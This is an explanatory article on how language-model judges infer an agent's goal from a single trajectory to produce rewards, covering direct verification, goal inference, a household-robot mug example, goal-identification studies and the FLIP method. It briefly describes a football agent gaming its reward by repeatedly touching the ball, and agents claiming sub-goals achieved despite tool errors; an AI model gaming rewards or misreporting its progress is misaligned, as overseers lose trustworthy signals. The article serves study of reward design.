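# Underdetermination of an agent's goal by a single trajectory

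## What does it mean to reward an agent for the goal its behaviour shows?

When an agent carries out a task once, several goals can usually explain everything it did, and an observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone which one is right. This underdetermination is a problem in machine learning and in the study of intention. Some methods for training robots and software agents now depend on overcoming it. In these methods, a language model, or a vision-language model (which also takes images or video as input), infers the agent's goal from a recording of its behaviour, and the agent receives a reward if the inferred goal matches the task a person had set.

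### Basic terms

The agent may be a robot arm, a program that operates a phone or web browser, or a character in a video game. It chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action or, in the definition of *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), to a probability for each possible action. Today the policy is usually a trained neural network. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. For agents that operate a graphical interface, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, write it as alternating screenshots and actions, beginning and ending with a screenshot. For a robot the record is often just a video.

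The instruction is the wording of the task that the agent receives. A goal is easiest to handle as a success condition, a test that a trajectory either passes or fails. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strict version of this, in which one policy learns many goals in Craftax, a survival and crafting game used as a research test bed. The wording of each goal defines its success condition. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the selected goal succeeds and 0 at every other moment, even if it makes progress towards that goal or completes a different one.

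A trajectory fulfils a goal if it meets the goal's success condition. *Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) adds a relation between goals, in which goal A satisfies goal B if every reasonable trajectory that fulfils A also fulfils B. For example, buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies the goal of buying a train ticket to Edinburgh. The reverse is not true, because buying a ticket for a later train would fulfil only the second goal. Two goal descriptions match if each satisfies the other, even if they are worded differently. "Find a large dining table" and "find a dining table for 10-12 people" match on a shopping site where tables of that size count as large, but might not match elsewhere.

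### Why hand-written rewards are scarce

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. A common version gives later rewards less weight and maximises E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. In robotics the reward is often a single number for the whole attempt. The algorithm has no other information about what the person wanted, so the policy improves at whatever the reward measures. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win.

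A programmer can write down the reward for a board game. Doing so is much harder for "build a shelter" in Minecraft, an example in *VLM-AR3L* (2026), or for making a good cup of coffee. Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *FoMo rewards* that nobody has a formula for a good cup. Murphy discusses the Minecraft goal "shear the sheep to obtain wool", where the training program cannot read the underlying state of the game. Even if it could, a single moment might not show whether the agent had sheared anything.

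For tasks on a computer, a program can sometimes inspect the result by checking that a file exists or that a setting has the right value. Xiong and colleagues call such checks precise but laborious to design and hard to extend to open-ended tasks. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) covers tasks so diverse that checking the final state of the system for each one is infeasible. In robotics, according to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), people usually label each attempt by hand, or engineers tune brittle reward functions by trial and error. These difficulties have led to interest in using a judge, which is a model that reads a trajectory and produces a description, a verdict or a score.

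### Two ways to use a judge

In direct verification, the judge receives the instruction g and the trajectory τ together and scores how well they fit. The simplest version returns 1 for success and 0 for failure:

r = M(g, τ), with r equal to 0 or 1.

The judge still has to work out what would count as success. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent was asked to change the line-length setting in VS Code, a code editor. It set a related option to 50 and left the requested setting alone. The existing judges they compared missed the failure because they checked only for the value. Lee and colleagues score each pair of video and instruction from 1 to 5 instead of giving a yes or no. Because the score depends on both, they can turn a success into a failure by keeping the video and swapping in a different instruction. This gives them the failed examples that robot datasets lack.

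In goal inference, the judge receives only the trajectory. It names a goal g′, and the reward is the similarity between that goal and the instruction:

r = s(g, g′).

The function s might count shared words or use a second model to compare meanings. This step can introduce its own errors. When Berkovitch and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether two goal descriptions satisfied each other, it agreed only moderately with human evaluation (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Human annotators agreed with one another at 0.77 on web tasks and 0.86 on Android tasks.

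*Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used a closely related design some years earlier to train agents to follow directions through simulated buildings. The ordinary success signal gave credit to an agent that reached the destination by a random route, and none to an agent that followed the directions but stopped slightly short. The paper therefore added a reward equal to the probability of reconstructing the original instruction from the path, which ranks the second attempt above the first. Lubana and colleagues later took a similar likelihood from a general-purpose language model. If the user says "pick up the cup" and the agent picks up a plate, the instruction should become less likely given the trajectory, and the reward should fall. In both methods, the model scores a known instruction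 and doesn't have to generate a goal itself. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026), the model does generate one, inferring an instruction from a written answer, and the method then compares it with the original instruction.

One reason to hide the instruction from the judge is that a judge who knows the task tends to describe the behaviour as if the agent were accomplishing it. For this reason, *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has its model describe a video of a robot before telling it the task. The drawback is that a judge without the instruction has to choose among all the goals the trajectory might show.

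### The mug in the sink

Suppose someone tells a household robot to "put the mug in the sink". The robot opens a cupboard, takes out a red mug, knocks a spoon to the floor, passes the stove, puts the mug in the sink and turns on the tap. Someone who watched a video of this without hearing the instruction would have to infer the robot's goal from its actions alone.

"Put the mug in the sink" is a fair answer. "Wash the mug" is also fair because it explains the tap, although people seldom wash a mug that has just come out of the cupboard. Someone who noticed the colour might say "put the red mug in the sink". Each answer produces a different reward for the same movements. The table uses a word-overlap score, which is twice the number of words the two sentences share divided by the total number of words in both. A repeated word counts each time it can be paired.

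| Goal the judge names (g′) | Reward s(g, g′) |
|---|---|
| put the mug in the sink | 1.00 |
| put the red mug in the sink | 0.92 |
| put the mug in the sink and turn on the tap | 0.71 |
| wash the mug | 0.44 |
| get a mug out of the cupboard | 0.31 |
| knock a spoon to the floor | 0.17 |

Word overlap is a crude measure, and a model that compared meanings would give different numbers. But it would still have to give "wash the mug" a lower score, since washing a mug is a different task from putting it in the sink. The mug is in the sink in every row, so the robot did what the person asked. A direct verifier that read the video correctly would return 1 each time, so the low rewards come entirely from the judge's choice of goal.

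A low reward has the same effect on the learning algorithm whether the behaviour was bad or the judge guessed the goal wrongly. If the judge names the washing as the goal, a low reward pushes the policy to leave the tap alone next time, which the person may not mind. If the judge names the spoon, a low reward pushes the policy to avoid the whole sequence, including the part that fulfilled the instruction.

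There is some evidence on how much such errors harm the trained policy. Lee and colleagues trained robot policies on three simulated manipulation tasks, using reward models of varying accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance. Their reward models scored task progress rather than inferring goals, so the figure does not carry over directly, but wrong scores lead to worse policies in the same way.

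The judge can also err in the robot's favour. If the mug slips and lands on the draining board, the judge may recognise the attempt, name the goal as "put the mug in the sink", and give full reward for a failure.

### What was asked, what the agent aimed at, and what happened

The slipped mug helps distinguish what the person asked for, what the robot aimed at and what happened, which coincide when all goes well. The person asked for the mug to be in the sink, and the robot presumably aimed at that, but the mug ended up on the draining board. In the original episode the mug did reach the sink, but the cupboard was also open, a spoon lay on the floor and the water was running. No one had asked for these things, and whether the robot aimed at any of them is a separate question.

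In training data, an agent's trajectory often doesn't accomplish what the instruction asked for. *AgentBrew* (2026) concerns agents that call software tools, and most of their trajectories fail to complete the original instruction. Training on these instructions paired with these trajectories would teach the policy to associate wrong behaviour with the stated task, so the method uses a language model to write a new instruction that fits what the trajectory accomplished. It first deletes the agent's written reasoning, because the agent may write that it has achieved a sub-goal when the tool has returned an error. The inferred "goal" therefore describes the trajectory's results and deliberately leaves out the agent's aims.

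An agent's aim does not depend on the result. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) requires any definition of intent to reflect this, and to exclude freak consequences that the agent could not have foreseen. In an example from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), a doctor operates on a patient, who dies. The doctor meant to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

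Young children already draw this distinction. In Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to perform certain acts on objects, and they could infer the intended acts without ever seeing them completed. In Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello's *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, an adult said "There!" after intentional actions and "Woops!" after accidental ones. The infants imitated almost twice as many of the intentional actions. However, they could use the adult's voice to tell the two apart, and the robot gives no such cue when the spoon falls.

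A judge's skill at inferring goals can both help and hurt when its answers determine the reward. If the judge is asked what the agent was trying to do, a good answer after a failed attempt names the intended act, and the agent is rewarded for trying. If the judge is asked what the agent accomplished, a complete answer includes unintended results, such as what happened to the spoon. A goal-inference reward works most smoothly when the agent accomplished what it was trying to do, because both questions then have the same answer. Berkovitch and colleagues assume that the trajectory fulfils the user's intent, which is reasonable for recordings of people who completed a task on a website but much less safe for a half-trained robot.

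The claim that a trained policy aims at anything is also contentious. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) acknowledges this and offers a test based on how the agent would choose. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to collect the money, because he would no longer want the fire if the money were coming anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen, since he would want the fire just as much if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

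On this test, the spoon's fall was almost certainly an accident, because a guarantee that it would fall anyway would have given the robot no reason to stay where it was. The tap is harder to judge. If the robot would have left it alone had the water been certain to run without its help, then it was aiming at running water. If its arm merely brushed the lever on the way back from the sink, the water was also an accident. The video doesn't show which is true, because it shows the tap turning only once, in a kitchen where the water was not already running.

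## Why do many goals fit one trajectory?

An observer who sees an agent succeed once learns little about its goal, however closely they watch. Simple counting shows why, both for goals in general and for the robot with the mug.

### What one success rules out

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a task as a set of trajectories. Trajectories in the set are successes, and all others are failures. If N different trajectories are possible in an environment, there are 2ᴺ possible goals, because specifying a goal means marking each trajectory as a success or a failure.

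Suppose a goal marks each of N possible trajectories as a success or a failure, so there are 2ᴺ possible goals. If the agent produces one trajectory and the observer assumes that it succeeded, this fixes one mark and leaves the other N − 1 free. Half of the goals, 2ᴺ⁻¹, still fit. With ten possible trajectories, one success reduces the number of possible goals from 1,024 to 512.

Halving the candidate goals gives the observer one bit of information, and identifying the goal would take N bits. By this count, a long and intricate trajectory gives no more information than a short one. People usually feel they learn more from intricate behaviour because they assume nobody would go to such trouble without a reason. That assumption may be good, but it is about how agents choose their actions, which this count leaves out.

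Any other trajectory, even one almost identical to the first, is a success under 256 of the 512 remaining goals and a failure under the other 256.

Real environments have far more than ten trajectories. A robot that chooses among four moves five times has 1,024 sequences of moves. The number of possible goals is then 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits, and one success rules out half of those goals.

More evidence helps narrow down the goal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for all the reward functions that fit the available evidence. Each new piece of evidence has its own feasible set, and only rewards in all of these sets remain candidates. In the ten-trajectory example, observing three different successes would leave 128 possible goals.

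The 512 goals are not all equally plausible, since hardly any of these sets is a goal anyone would have. For example, "trajectories 2, 5 and 9, but no others" is a legitimate set but a very strange thing to want. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues search only within a chosen collection of specifications. The count does show that the observer needs some assumption from outside the trajectory, even if only about which goals are worth considering.

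### Thirty-one goals for one mug

Restricting the candidates to goals that fit in a short sentence still leaves plenty. Five facts about the kitchen changed while the robot was at work:

- the cupboard is open
- the mug is out of the cupboard
- the mug is in the sink
- the spoon is on the floor
- the tap is running

A goal might require one or more of these five facts. Each fact is either part of the goal or not, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations, or 31 without the empty one, and the robot's trajectory fulfils all 31.

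Sixteen of these goals include "the mug is in the sink", because each of the other four facts can be included or left out. One of the 16 is the instruction by itself. The other 15 are superset goals, which add at least one other fact to the instruction.

Some of the 31 goals differ only in wording. A mug in the sink can't also be in the cupboard, so adding "out of the cupboard" to a goal that already mentions the sink changes nothing. The 16 goals that include the sink reduce to eight distinct success conditions, so the total falls from 31 to 23.

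In other ways the list is much too short. It has no either-or goals, such as "put the mug in the sink or on the draining board", and it ignores the order of events. It also omits everything that stayed the same, such as the stove being off and the mug being in one piece, though most people who ask for a mug in the sink would want both. Adding five unchanged facts to the five changed ones raises the number of combinations from 31 to 1,023. The total depends on which facts someone thinks to write down, so there is no correct number of goals for the episode.

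### Four kinds of surplus goal

The satisfaction relation can be used to compare the instruction with the other goals that fit the trajectory. Goal A satisfies goal B if every reasonable trajectory for A is also a reasonable trajectory for B. Berkovitch and colleagues call two goals a partial match when only one satisfies the other, as with the train tickets to Edinburgh.

There are two questions to ask about any surplus goal, and the four possible pairs of answers correspond to four kinds.

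| Kind of goal | Example | Does it satisfy the instruction? | Does the instruction satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental outcome | knock a spoon to the floor | no | no |
| Superset goal | put the mug in the sink and turn on the tap | yes | no |
| Waypoint | get the mug out of the cupboard | no | yes |
| Redescription | put the cup in the basin | yes | yes |

**Incidental outcomes.** *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription* (Sinigaglia and Butterfill, 2016) describes a woman called Lucina who is waving her arms in the street. She may attract someone's attention, hail a taxi or get some exercise, but only some of these outcomes are goals of her action. Similarly, the spoon on the floor is an outcome of the robot's movements but may not be a goal. A robot could knock down a spoon without touching the mug, or move the mug without disturbing the spoon, but this trajectory does both.

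**Superset goals.** A superset goal has more requirements, so fewer trajectories satisfy it, which can make the name confusing. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues combine two tasks by taking the trajectories that satisfy both, so the combined reward is the smaller of the two rewards and equals 1 only if both do. If a judge correctly reports that the robot put the mug in the sink and turned on the tap, then the robot has carried out the instruction to put the mug in the sink, whatever score it deserves for turning on the tap.

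**Waypoints.** The mug began in the cupboard, so the robot had to take it out before putting it in the sink. Every trajectory that fulfils the instruction includes this step, but many others stop after it. A judge that names only this waypoint does not establish whether the robot put the mug in the sink.

An agent may also have left a waypoint by the end of the trajectory. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues have an operator for this, "once a", which is true if a held at some earlier moment. "Once beside the stove" is true of the robot even though it is now at the sink. But if the robot could have taken another route to the sink, the instruction didn't require passing the stove, and the answers in the table become "no" and "no", the same as for the spoon. The satisfaction relation doesn't distinguish an optional waypoint from an incidental outcome. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know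 whether going past the stove helped the robot reach the sink.

**Redescriptions.** "Put the cup in the basin" picks out the same trajectories as the instruction in different words. "Put the red mug in the sink" does too if the kitchen's only mug is red, but it is a stricter goal if there is also a blue one. Similarly, in an example from Berkovitch and colleagues, "order a pepperoni pizza" satisfies "order a large pepperoni pizza" on a website where large is the default size.

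If the recording ends before the mug is clean, "wash the mug" belongs to none of these kinds, since the robot would have started on that goal but not yet fulfilled it. Allowing unfinished goals makes the list of candidates even longer, because almost anything a person does with a mug could come next.

Some training methods benefit from the fact that one trajectory fits so many goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a method that stores each attempt with its original goal and again with other goals. In the simplest version, the additional goal is the attempt's final state. This substitution is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. *AgentBrew* applies a similar idea to instructions in words, and its rewritten instruction can mention only things for which the trajectory gives evidence. All 31 mug goals meet that condition,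 so any of them would make a truthful training example, but a goal-inference reward needs the one the person asked for.

### How well people recover a known goal

Berkovitch and colleagues tested how often people can work out a user's goal from a recording of what the user did. The goals were known because someone had written down each task before a person carried it out. The recordings came from two datasets for training software agents, Mind2Web for websites and Android in the Zoo for Android phones.

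Two language-technology practitioners who didn't know the datasets each wrote the most likely goal for 50 recordings of each type. An annotator then compared their descriptions with the original tasks and with each other.

| Comparison | No match | Partial match | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: person and original task | 7% | 13% | 80% |
| Web: person and person | 9% | 10% | 81% |
| Android: person and original task | 2% | 22% | 76% |
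| Android: person and person | 2% | 4% | 94% |

Many of the partial matches on Android occurred because the phone was already in the requested state, so people described a less specific goal than the original task. One task was "Turn WiFi on", but the WiFi was already on. The recording only showed someone opening the WiFi settings, so people described the goal as something like "Show WiFi settings".

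The two people agreed with each other far more often than with the original task. For at least 18% of the Android recordings (94% minus 76%), they agreed on a goal that didn't match the user's. Agreement among observers is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right goal, because they may just be making the same reasonable assumption.

In one of the web recordings, the user's task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only truck on the page that had them was also the cheapest. Both people wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck, which is the more usual reason for choosing one. Nothing the user had done before the choice suggested that wheel size mattered.

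For 72% of the web recordings, all three descriptions matched (the original and one from each person). For 24%, two of the three matched, and for the rest none did. Berkovitch and colleagues conclude that most Mind2Web trajectories are probably unambiguous. This is compatible with the counting argument, because people share many assumptions about what shoppers and travellers want. The text that computer users type also helps identify their goals, and a robot in a kitchen leaves no such text. On Android, the recordings that both people and models found easiest contained search queries, in which the user more or less wrote out the goal.

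Even typed text may not show how specific the user's goal was. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have wanted that particular restaurant, any sushi restaurant, or any restaurant in the area, and the booking fulfils all three goals. Berkovitch and colleagues expect a model to give the goal that is most likely given the kinds of task in the dataset.

They also asked two leading models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to describe each recording step by step before stating the goal. People checked 100 predictions per dataset. GPT-4o then scored the full test sets, which contained 1,013 web recordings and 506 Android recordings.

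| Recordings and model | Trajectory fulfils the description | No match | Partial match | Match | Match according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, GPT-4 | 86% | 14% | 42% | 44% | 42% |
| Web, Gemini 1.5 | 87% | 20% | 22% | 58% | 54% |
| Android, GPT-4 | 78% | 22% | 19% | 59% | 34% |
| Android, Gemini 1.5 | 88% | 17% | 26% | 57% | 36% |

These results are from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced both. Training on the task can also help a great deal. In *Act2Intention*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model and raised its accuracy at understanding intentions on phones by 32 percentage points.

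The old results still show the gap between fulfilment and matching. On web tasks, the trajectory fulfilled 86% of GPT-4's descriptions, but only 44% matched the original task. In the 42% of cases that make up the difference, GPT-4 named something the user had accomplished that wasn't the original goal.

The automatic scores need more caution. If half of all pairs of goals satisfied each other and GPT-4o labeled half of all pairs that way, its kappa of 0.48 would correspond to agreement with human evaluation on about 74% of pairs. Match rates on Android are more than 20 percentage points lower in the automatic evaluation than in the human one, though GPT-4o's errors may not explain the whole gap. The human evaluators first discarded 17% of the Android examples, mainly because the recording did not fulfil its own task, while the automatic evaluation kept them all.

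### Missing evidence and judge error

Two people might open the WiFi settings on their phones for different reasons. One wants to turn on the WiFi and finds that it is already on, while the other only wants to look at the settings. The recordings of what they do are identical, so a model that sees nothing else can't tell the two people apart. If it gives a single answer for both, it is wrong about at least one of them. Even a more capable model can do no better than name the more common goal. If 70 out of 100 people who produce this recording want the WiFi on, the best possible model is right 70% of the time.

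In another example, from *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), the task is to delete all emails from a certain sender, who turns out not to have sent any.

The same difficulty affects any goal that contains an "if". Some of the Android tasks were to open an app, installing it first if necessary. When the app was already on the phone, the recording showed only someone opening it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a grid world in which a robot must reach a charging tile without touching lava, and must dry off before charging if it has stepped in water. A robot that never gets wet fulfils this goal, but it also fulfils the simpler goal without the drying rule, so an observer can't tell from its path which goal it had.

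Additional recordings could settle these cases, for example one in which the WiFi starts off or the robot falls in the water. Other ambiguity remains however much behaviour the observer sees. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what an observer can learn about a reward function from unlimited data. Two different reward functions may lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, and then no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The simplest case is doubling every reward, which leaves the best policies as they were. Another is to choose a number Φ(s) for every state s and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

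R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here a is the action and γ is the discount factor. The agent might receive a bonus for approaching the sink and lose it when it moves away. This changes the individual rewards without changing which policies are best.

Skalse and colleagues point out that such ambiguity is often harmless. Someone who only wants the best policy can use any reward function that has the same best policies as the true one. In general, let D(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let U(R) be what the observer wants to compute from R. The ambiguity is harmless if D(R₁) = D(R₂) always implies U(R₁) = U(R₂).

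The same test shows why ambiguity about the goal matters so much for a goal-inference reward, which depends on the goal the judge names. A direct verifier only has to decide whether the trajectory satisfies the instruction.

Judges also make ordinary mistakes, missing an answer that the recording contains. On Android, the models often confused whether a setting ended up on or off. People made no such errors when the original task was specific and unambiguous. The study assumed that each recording fulfilled the user's goal, so the 12% to 22% of model descriptions that the recording did not fulfil were also mistakes.

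Other errors came from poor reasoning about what users know. When a user wanted recent news about Apple stock, a model might give the goal as reading one particular article, which the user could hardly have known about beforehand. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency and often wrote vague or procedural goals. About 12% of its web descriptions began with "Navigate".

Human performance gives a rough idea of how much of the models' shortfall was avoidable. On the web, people matched the original task 80% of the time and Gemini 58%. Most of the gap was probably judge error, since people did better with the same kind of recording, although the two samples were different. The 20% that people missed includes both cases like the truck and their own mistakes, which are harder to separate.

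Cohen and colleagues had experts write new goal descriptions for 100 Android recordings. They then scored Gemini 1.5 Pro's descriptions from 0 to 1 by how many facts they shared with a reference description. The model scored 0.635 against the original labels and 0.724 against the experts' descriptions. Some of its apparent errors were probably omissions of details that were in the original labels but not in the recordings.

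## How does a goal-inference reward settle on one goal?

The simplest way to get a single goal from a judge is to ask for one. FLIP (FLipped Inference for Prompt reconstruction), which Wang and colleagues proposed in February 2026, asks a judge what instruction a written answer suggests and scores the answer by that instruction. They tested FLIP only on text and left video and robotics for future work, but their derivation gives the conditions under which a single guess is good enough, and those conditions also apply to trajectories.

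### From many instructions to one

Let g be the real instruction, y the answer, and g′ an instruction that the judge might infer. The judge gives each possible g′ a probability p(g′ | y). Adding up over all of them gives the distribution of the reward:

p(r | g, y) = Σ p(r | g, g′) p(g′ | y), summed over g′.

The formula holds because the judge never sees g, so its guess depends only on y, and because the final comparison involves only the two instructions. If the similarity function s gives a fixed number for each pair of instructions, the expected reward is

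E[r | g, y] = Σ s(g, g′) p(g′ | y).

Nobody can list every possible instruction, so Wang and colleagues replace the sum with one term. They take the most probable instruction, g*, and set the reward to s(g, g*). This step needs two assumptions:

- The probability is sharply concentrated around g*, so the other instructions hardly matter.
- Small changes to g* hardly change its similarity to g, so it doesn't matter which of several close wordings the judge picks.

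In practice, the judge is prompted to infer the instruction that would "most plausibly generate the given response", and it writes one down, also without searching for g*. If it samples each word according to its probability, the reward equals the expected reward on average, but any single reward may be far from it. If it always picks the most likely next word, it will often produce g* or something close, but this isn't guaranteed.

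For s, FLIP uses the F1 score, which is the word-overlap score from the earlier mug table, computed after removing articles and punctuation. This lowers the score of "wash the mug" against "put the mug in the sink" from 0.44 to 0.33. F1 fits the second assumption badly. "Place the cup in the basin" means much the same as the instruction, but it scores 0.25, less than "wash the mug", because the only remaining word it shares with the instruction is "in".

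Even so, F1 worked best of the nine similarity measures Wang and colleagues compared. With four Qwen3 models as judges, its accuracy averaged 37.4%, against 36.1% for BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, and 31.8% for asking a 32-billion-parameter model how similar the instructions were. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instruction inferred from a worse answer is often related but too broad or too specific, and that F1 penalises the difference in wording more reliably. F1 therefore also gives lower scores to superset goals.

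### What happens when two goals are almost equally likely

Suppose a judge watches the robot put the mug in the sink and turn on the tap, and considers three possible goals. The similarities in the table are invented and need not come from F1.

| Possible goal | Similarity to the instruction | Probability | Probability after a small shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| put the mug in the sink | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
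| rinse the mug | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| do the washing-up | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At first, the most probable goal is the instruction itself, so the single-goal reward is 1. The expected reward is

0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.555.

Filming the same robot actions from an angle that makes the water easier to see could move 0.04 of the probability from the first goal to the second. "Rinse the mug" would then become the most probable goal, and the single-goal reward would drop from 1 to 0.3. The expected reward would drop only from 0.555 to 0.527.

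Wording can have the same effect. If the judge splits the original 0.40 equally between "put the mug in the sink" and "place the mug in the sink", each gets 0.20. "Rinse the mug" is then the most probable single sentence at 0.35, although putting the mug in the sink is still the most probable goal. The expected reward stays the same as long as s gives both wordings the same score.

These jumps can cause a learning algorithm to discourage successful attempts. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the policy makes several attempts at the same instruction, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight attempts put the mug in the sink, and the judge uses the original probabilities for three of them and the shifted probabilities for the other three. The last two attempts drop the mug on the floor and score 0.1 under either method. With single-goal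 rewards, the average is 0.51 and three of the successful attempts fall below it, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat them. With expected rewards, the average is 0.43 and all six successful attempts are above it.

The expected reward takes more compute to estimate because the judge has to make many guesses. In this example, one random guess gives a reward with a standard deviation of 0.37, and averaging 16 guesses reduces that to 0.09. Averaging can't correct the judge's probabilities if they are wrong. If the judge gave "rinse the mug" a probability of 0.90 and the instruction 0.10, the expected reward for a perfectly good attempt would be 0.37.

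### How well FLIP works on text

Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on 1,313 instructions from RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. The judge must pick the best of four answers to each instruction, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They used 13 small language models, with at most 8 billion parameters each. FLIP's accuracy averaged 34.5%. The same models averaged 17.3% when they scored each answer from 1 to 10, 19.7% when they compared answers in pairs, and 21.0% when they chose from all four at once.

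It's odd for all three baselines to do worse than chance. The explanation is that Wang and colleagues counted ties and unreadable outputs as errors. They argue that a training program can't use such an output, which is true, but the rule mixes poor judgement with poor formatting. They also report accuracy on valid outputs alone:

| Subset | FLIP, all outputs | Choosing from four, all outputs | FLIP, valid outputs | Choosing from four, valid outputs |
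|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 59.6% | 27.3% | 61.3% | 40.8% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 19.5% | 30.7% | 29.5% |
| Precise instruction following | 23.3% | 18.0% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| Maths | 27.2% | 19.1% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Average | 34.5% | 21.0% | 40.2% | 34.3% |

FLIP's lead over the best baseline shrinks from 13.5 points to 5.9, and nearly all of the remaining lead comes from the subset that tests staying on topic. The comparison is rough because each method produced valid outputs for a different set of questions. This pattern is expected, because the judge can infer a different instruction from an off-topic answer, but will usually infer the same question from a maths answer with a mistake in the last line as from a correct one. FLIP can still detect some factual errors. If someone asks which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is pandas, the judge may infer a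 question about China.

An off-topic answer can score almost as high as a good one. For an instruction to give reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, a good answer scored 0.341 and an answer about changes in public opinion scored 0.318.

Judging improves with model size. With models of 12 to 32 billion parameters, FLIP still averaged higher than pairwise comparison (37.2% to 33.9%), but it scored lower on factuality (27.9% to 32.9%) and maths (26.3% to 36.1%). Small models trained as reward models did much better than FLIP on all four subsets. One with 0.6 billion parameters reached 79.5% on staying on topic and 71.6% on maths, though under slightly more generous scoring. Wang and colleagues recommend using a trained reward model where a suitable one exists.

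They also used FLIP to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 12,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and measured its average score on five benchmarks.

| Judge | Before training | Trained on the judge's direct scores | Trained with FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 |

FLIP's advantage over direct scoring is about one point. The largest gain was on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where the score rose from 75.4 to 81.3 with the smaller judge. With the same judge, the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 44.9 to 43.1. FLIP can therefore provide a usable training signal for text, at least when the alternative is direct scoring by a small model.

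### Why text may reveal its instruction better than a trajectory

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that several instructions could in theory produce the same response, but they observed no such cases in their data. This is weak evidence that each response has only one plausible instruction. In a dataset that pairs each response with the instruction that produced it, a second instruction would appear only if two instructions happened to get the same response. That is unlikely for long answers, even if many instructions would have suited them.

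The paper's own atomic bomb example suggests the opposite. The judge inferred from the good answer that the instruction asked for a balanced analysis in a neutral tone. The answer fits both that inferred instruction and the real one, which didn't mention tone.

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) describe the relation between prompts and responses as many-to-many. They trained a model to generate text backwards, starting from the end of a response and continuing into the prompt. The model recovered about 65% of 100 test prompts exactly when the responses came from the small model it had learned to reverse. In a separate comparison, with responses from Llama-2 7B, it recovered 17%.

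Part of that drop comes from differences between the models' vocabularies, so it doesn't measure ambiguity directly. The recovered prompts were also close in meaning to the originals in both cases, with average similarities of 86 and 84 out of 100. It seems that the gist of a request can be recovered from a response much more reliably than the exact request.

Longer answers should help, and FLIP did have its biggest advantage over direct judging on long ones. To see why, consider two possible instructions, g₁ and g₂. The evidence between them is the sum, over all the words in the answer, of

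log [p(next word | g₁, words so far) / p(next word | g₂, words so far)].

If each word favours the right instruction by only 0.05 bits on average, 200 words provide 10 bits of evidence, which multiplies the odds by about 1,000. But a 200-frame video provides no evidence about which of two goals a robot has if it would have moved the same way under both. For example, putting a mug in the sink to get it out of the way may look just like putting it there to wash later. A longer recording helps only if it includes moments when the robot would act differently under the two goals.

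Text also has the advantage that an answer can repeat the question. Before training with FLIP, 29.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on one benchmark repeated part of the prompt word for word, and 34.3% paraphrased it. After training, the share of partial copies fell to 20.3% and the share of paraphrases stayed about the same, although FLIP rewards might have encouraged more repetition.

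Wang and colleagues also left out a subset of RewardBench2 whose answers are single words, because FLIP needs enough context. An answer such as "Paris" could fit thousands of questions. A short video of a mug going into a sink has more detail, but much of that detail may be the same whatever the goal was.

### Scoring the instruction's likelihood

One alternative is to skip the guess and ask how probable the real instruction is, given the trajectory. Lubana and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called FoMo rewards. A language model receives the video in a form it can process, and the reward is the log-probability of the instruction, added up word by word:

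r = log p(g | τ) = Σ log p(next word of g | τ, earlier words of g).

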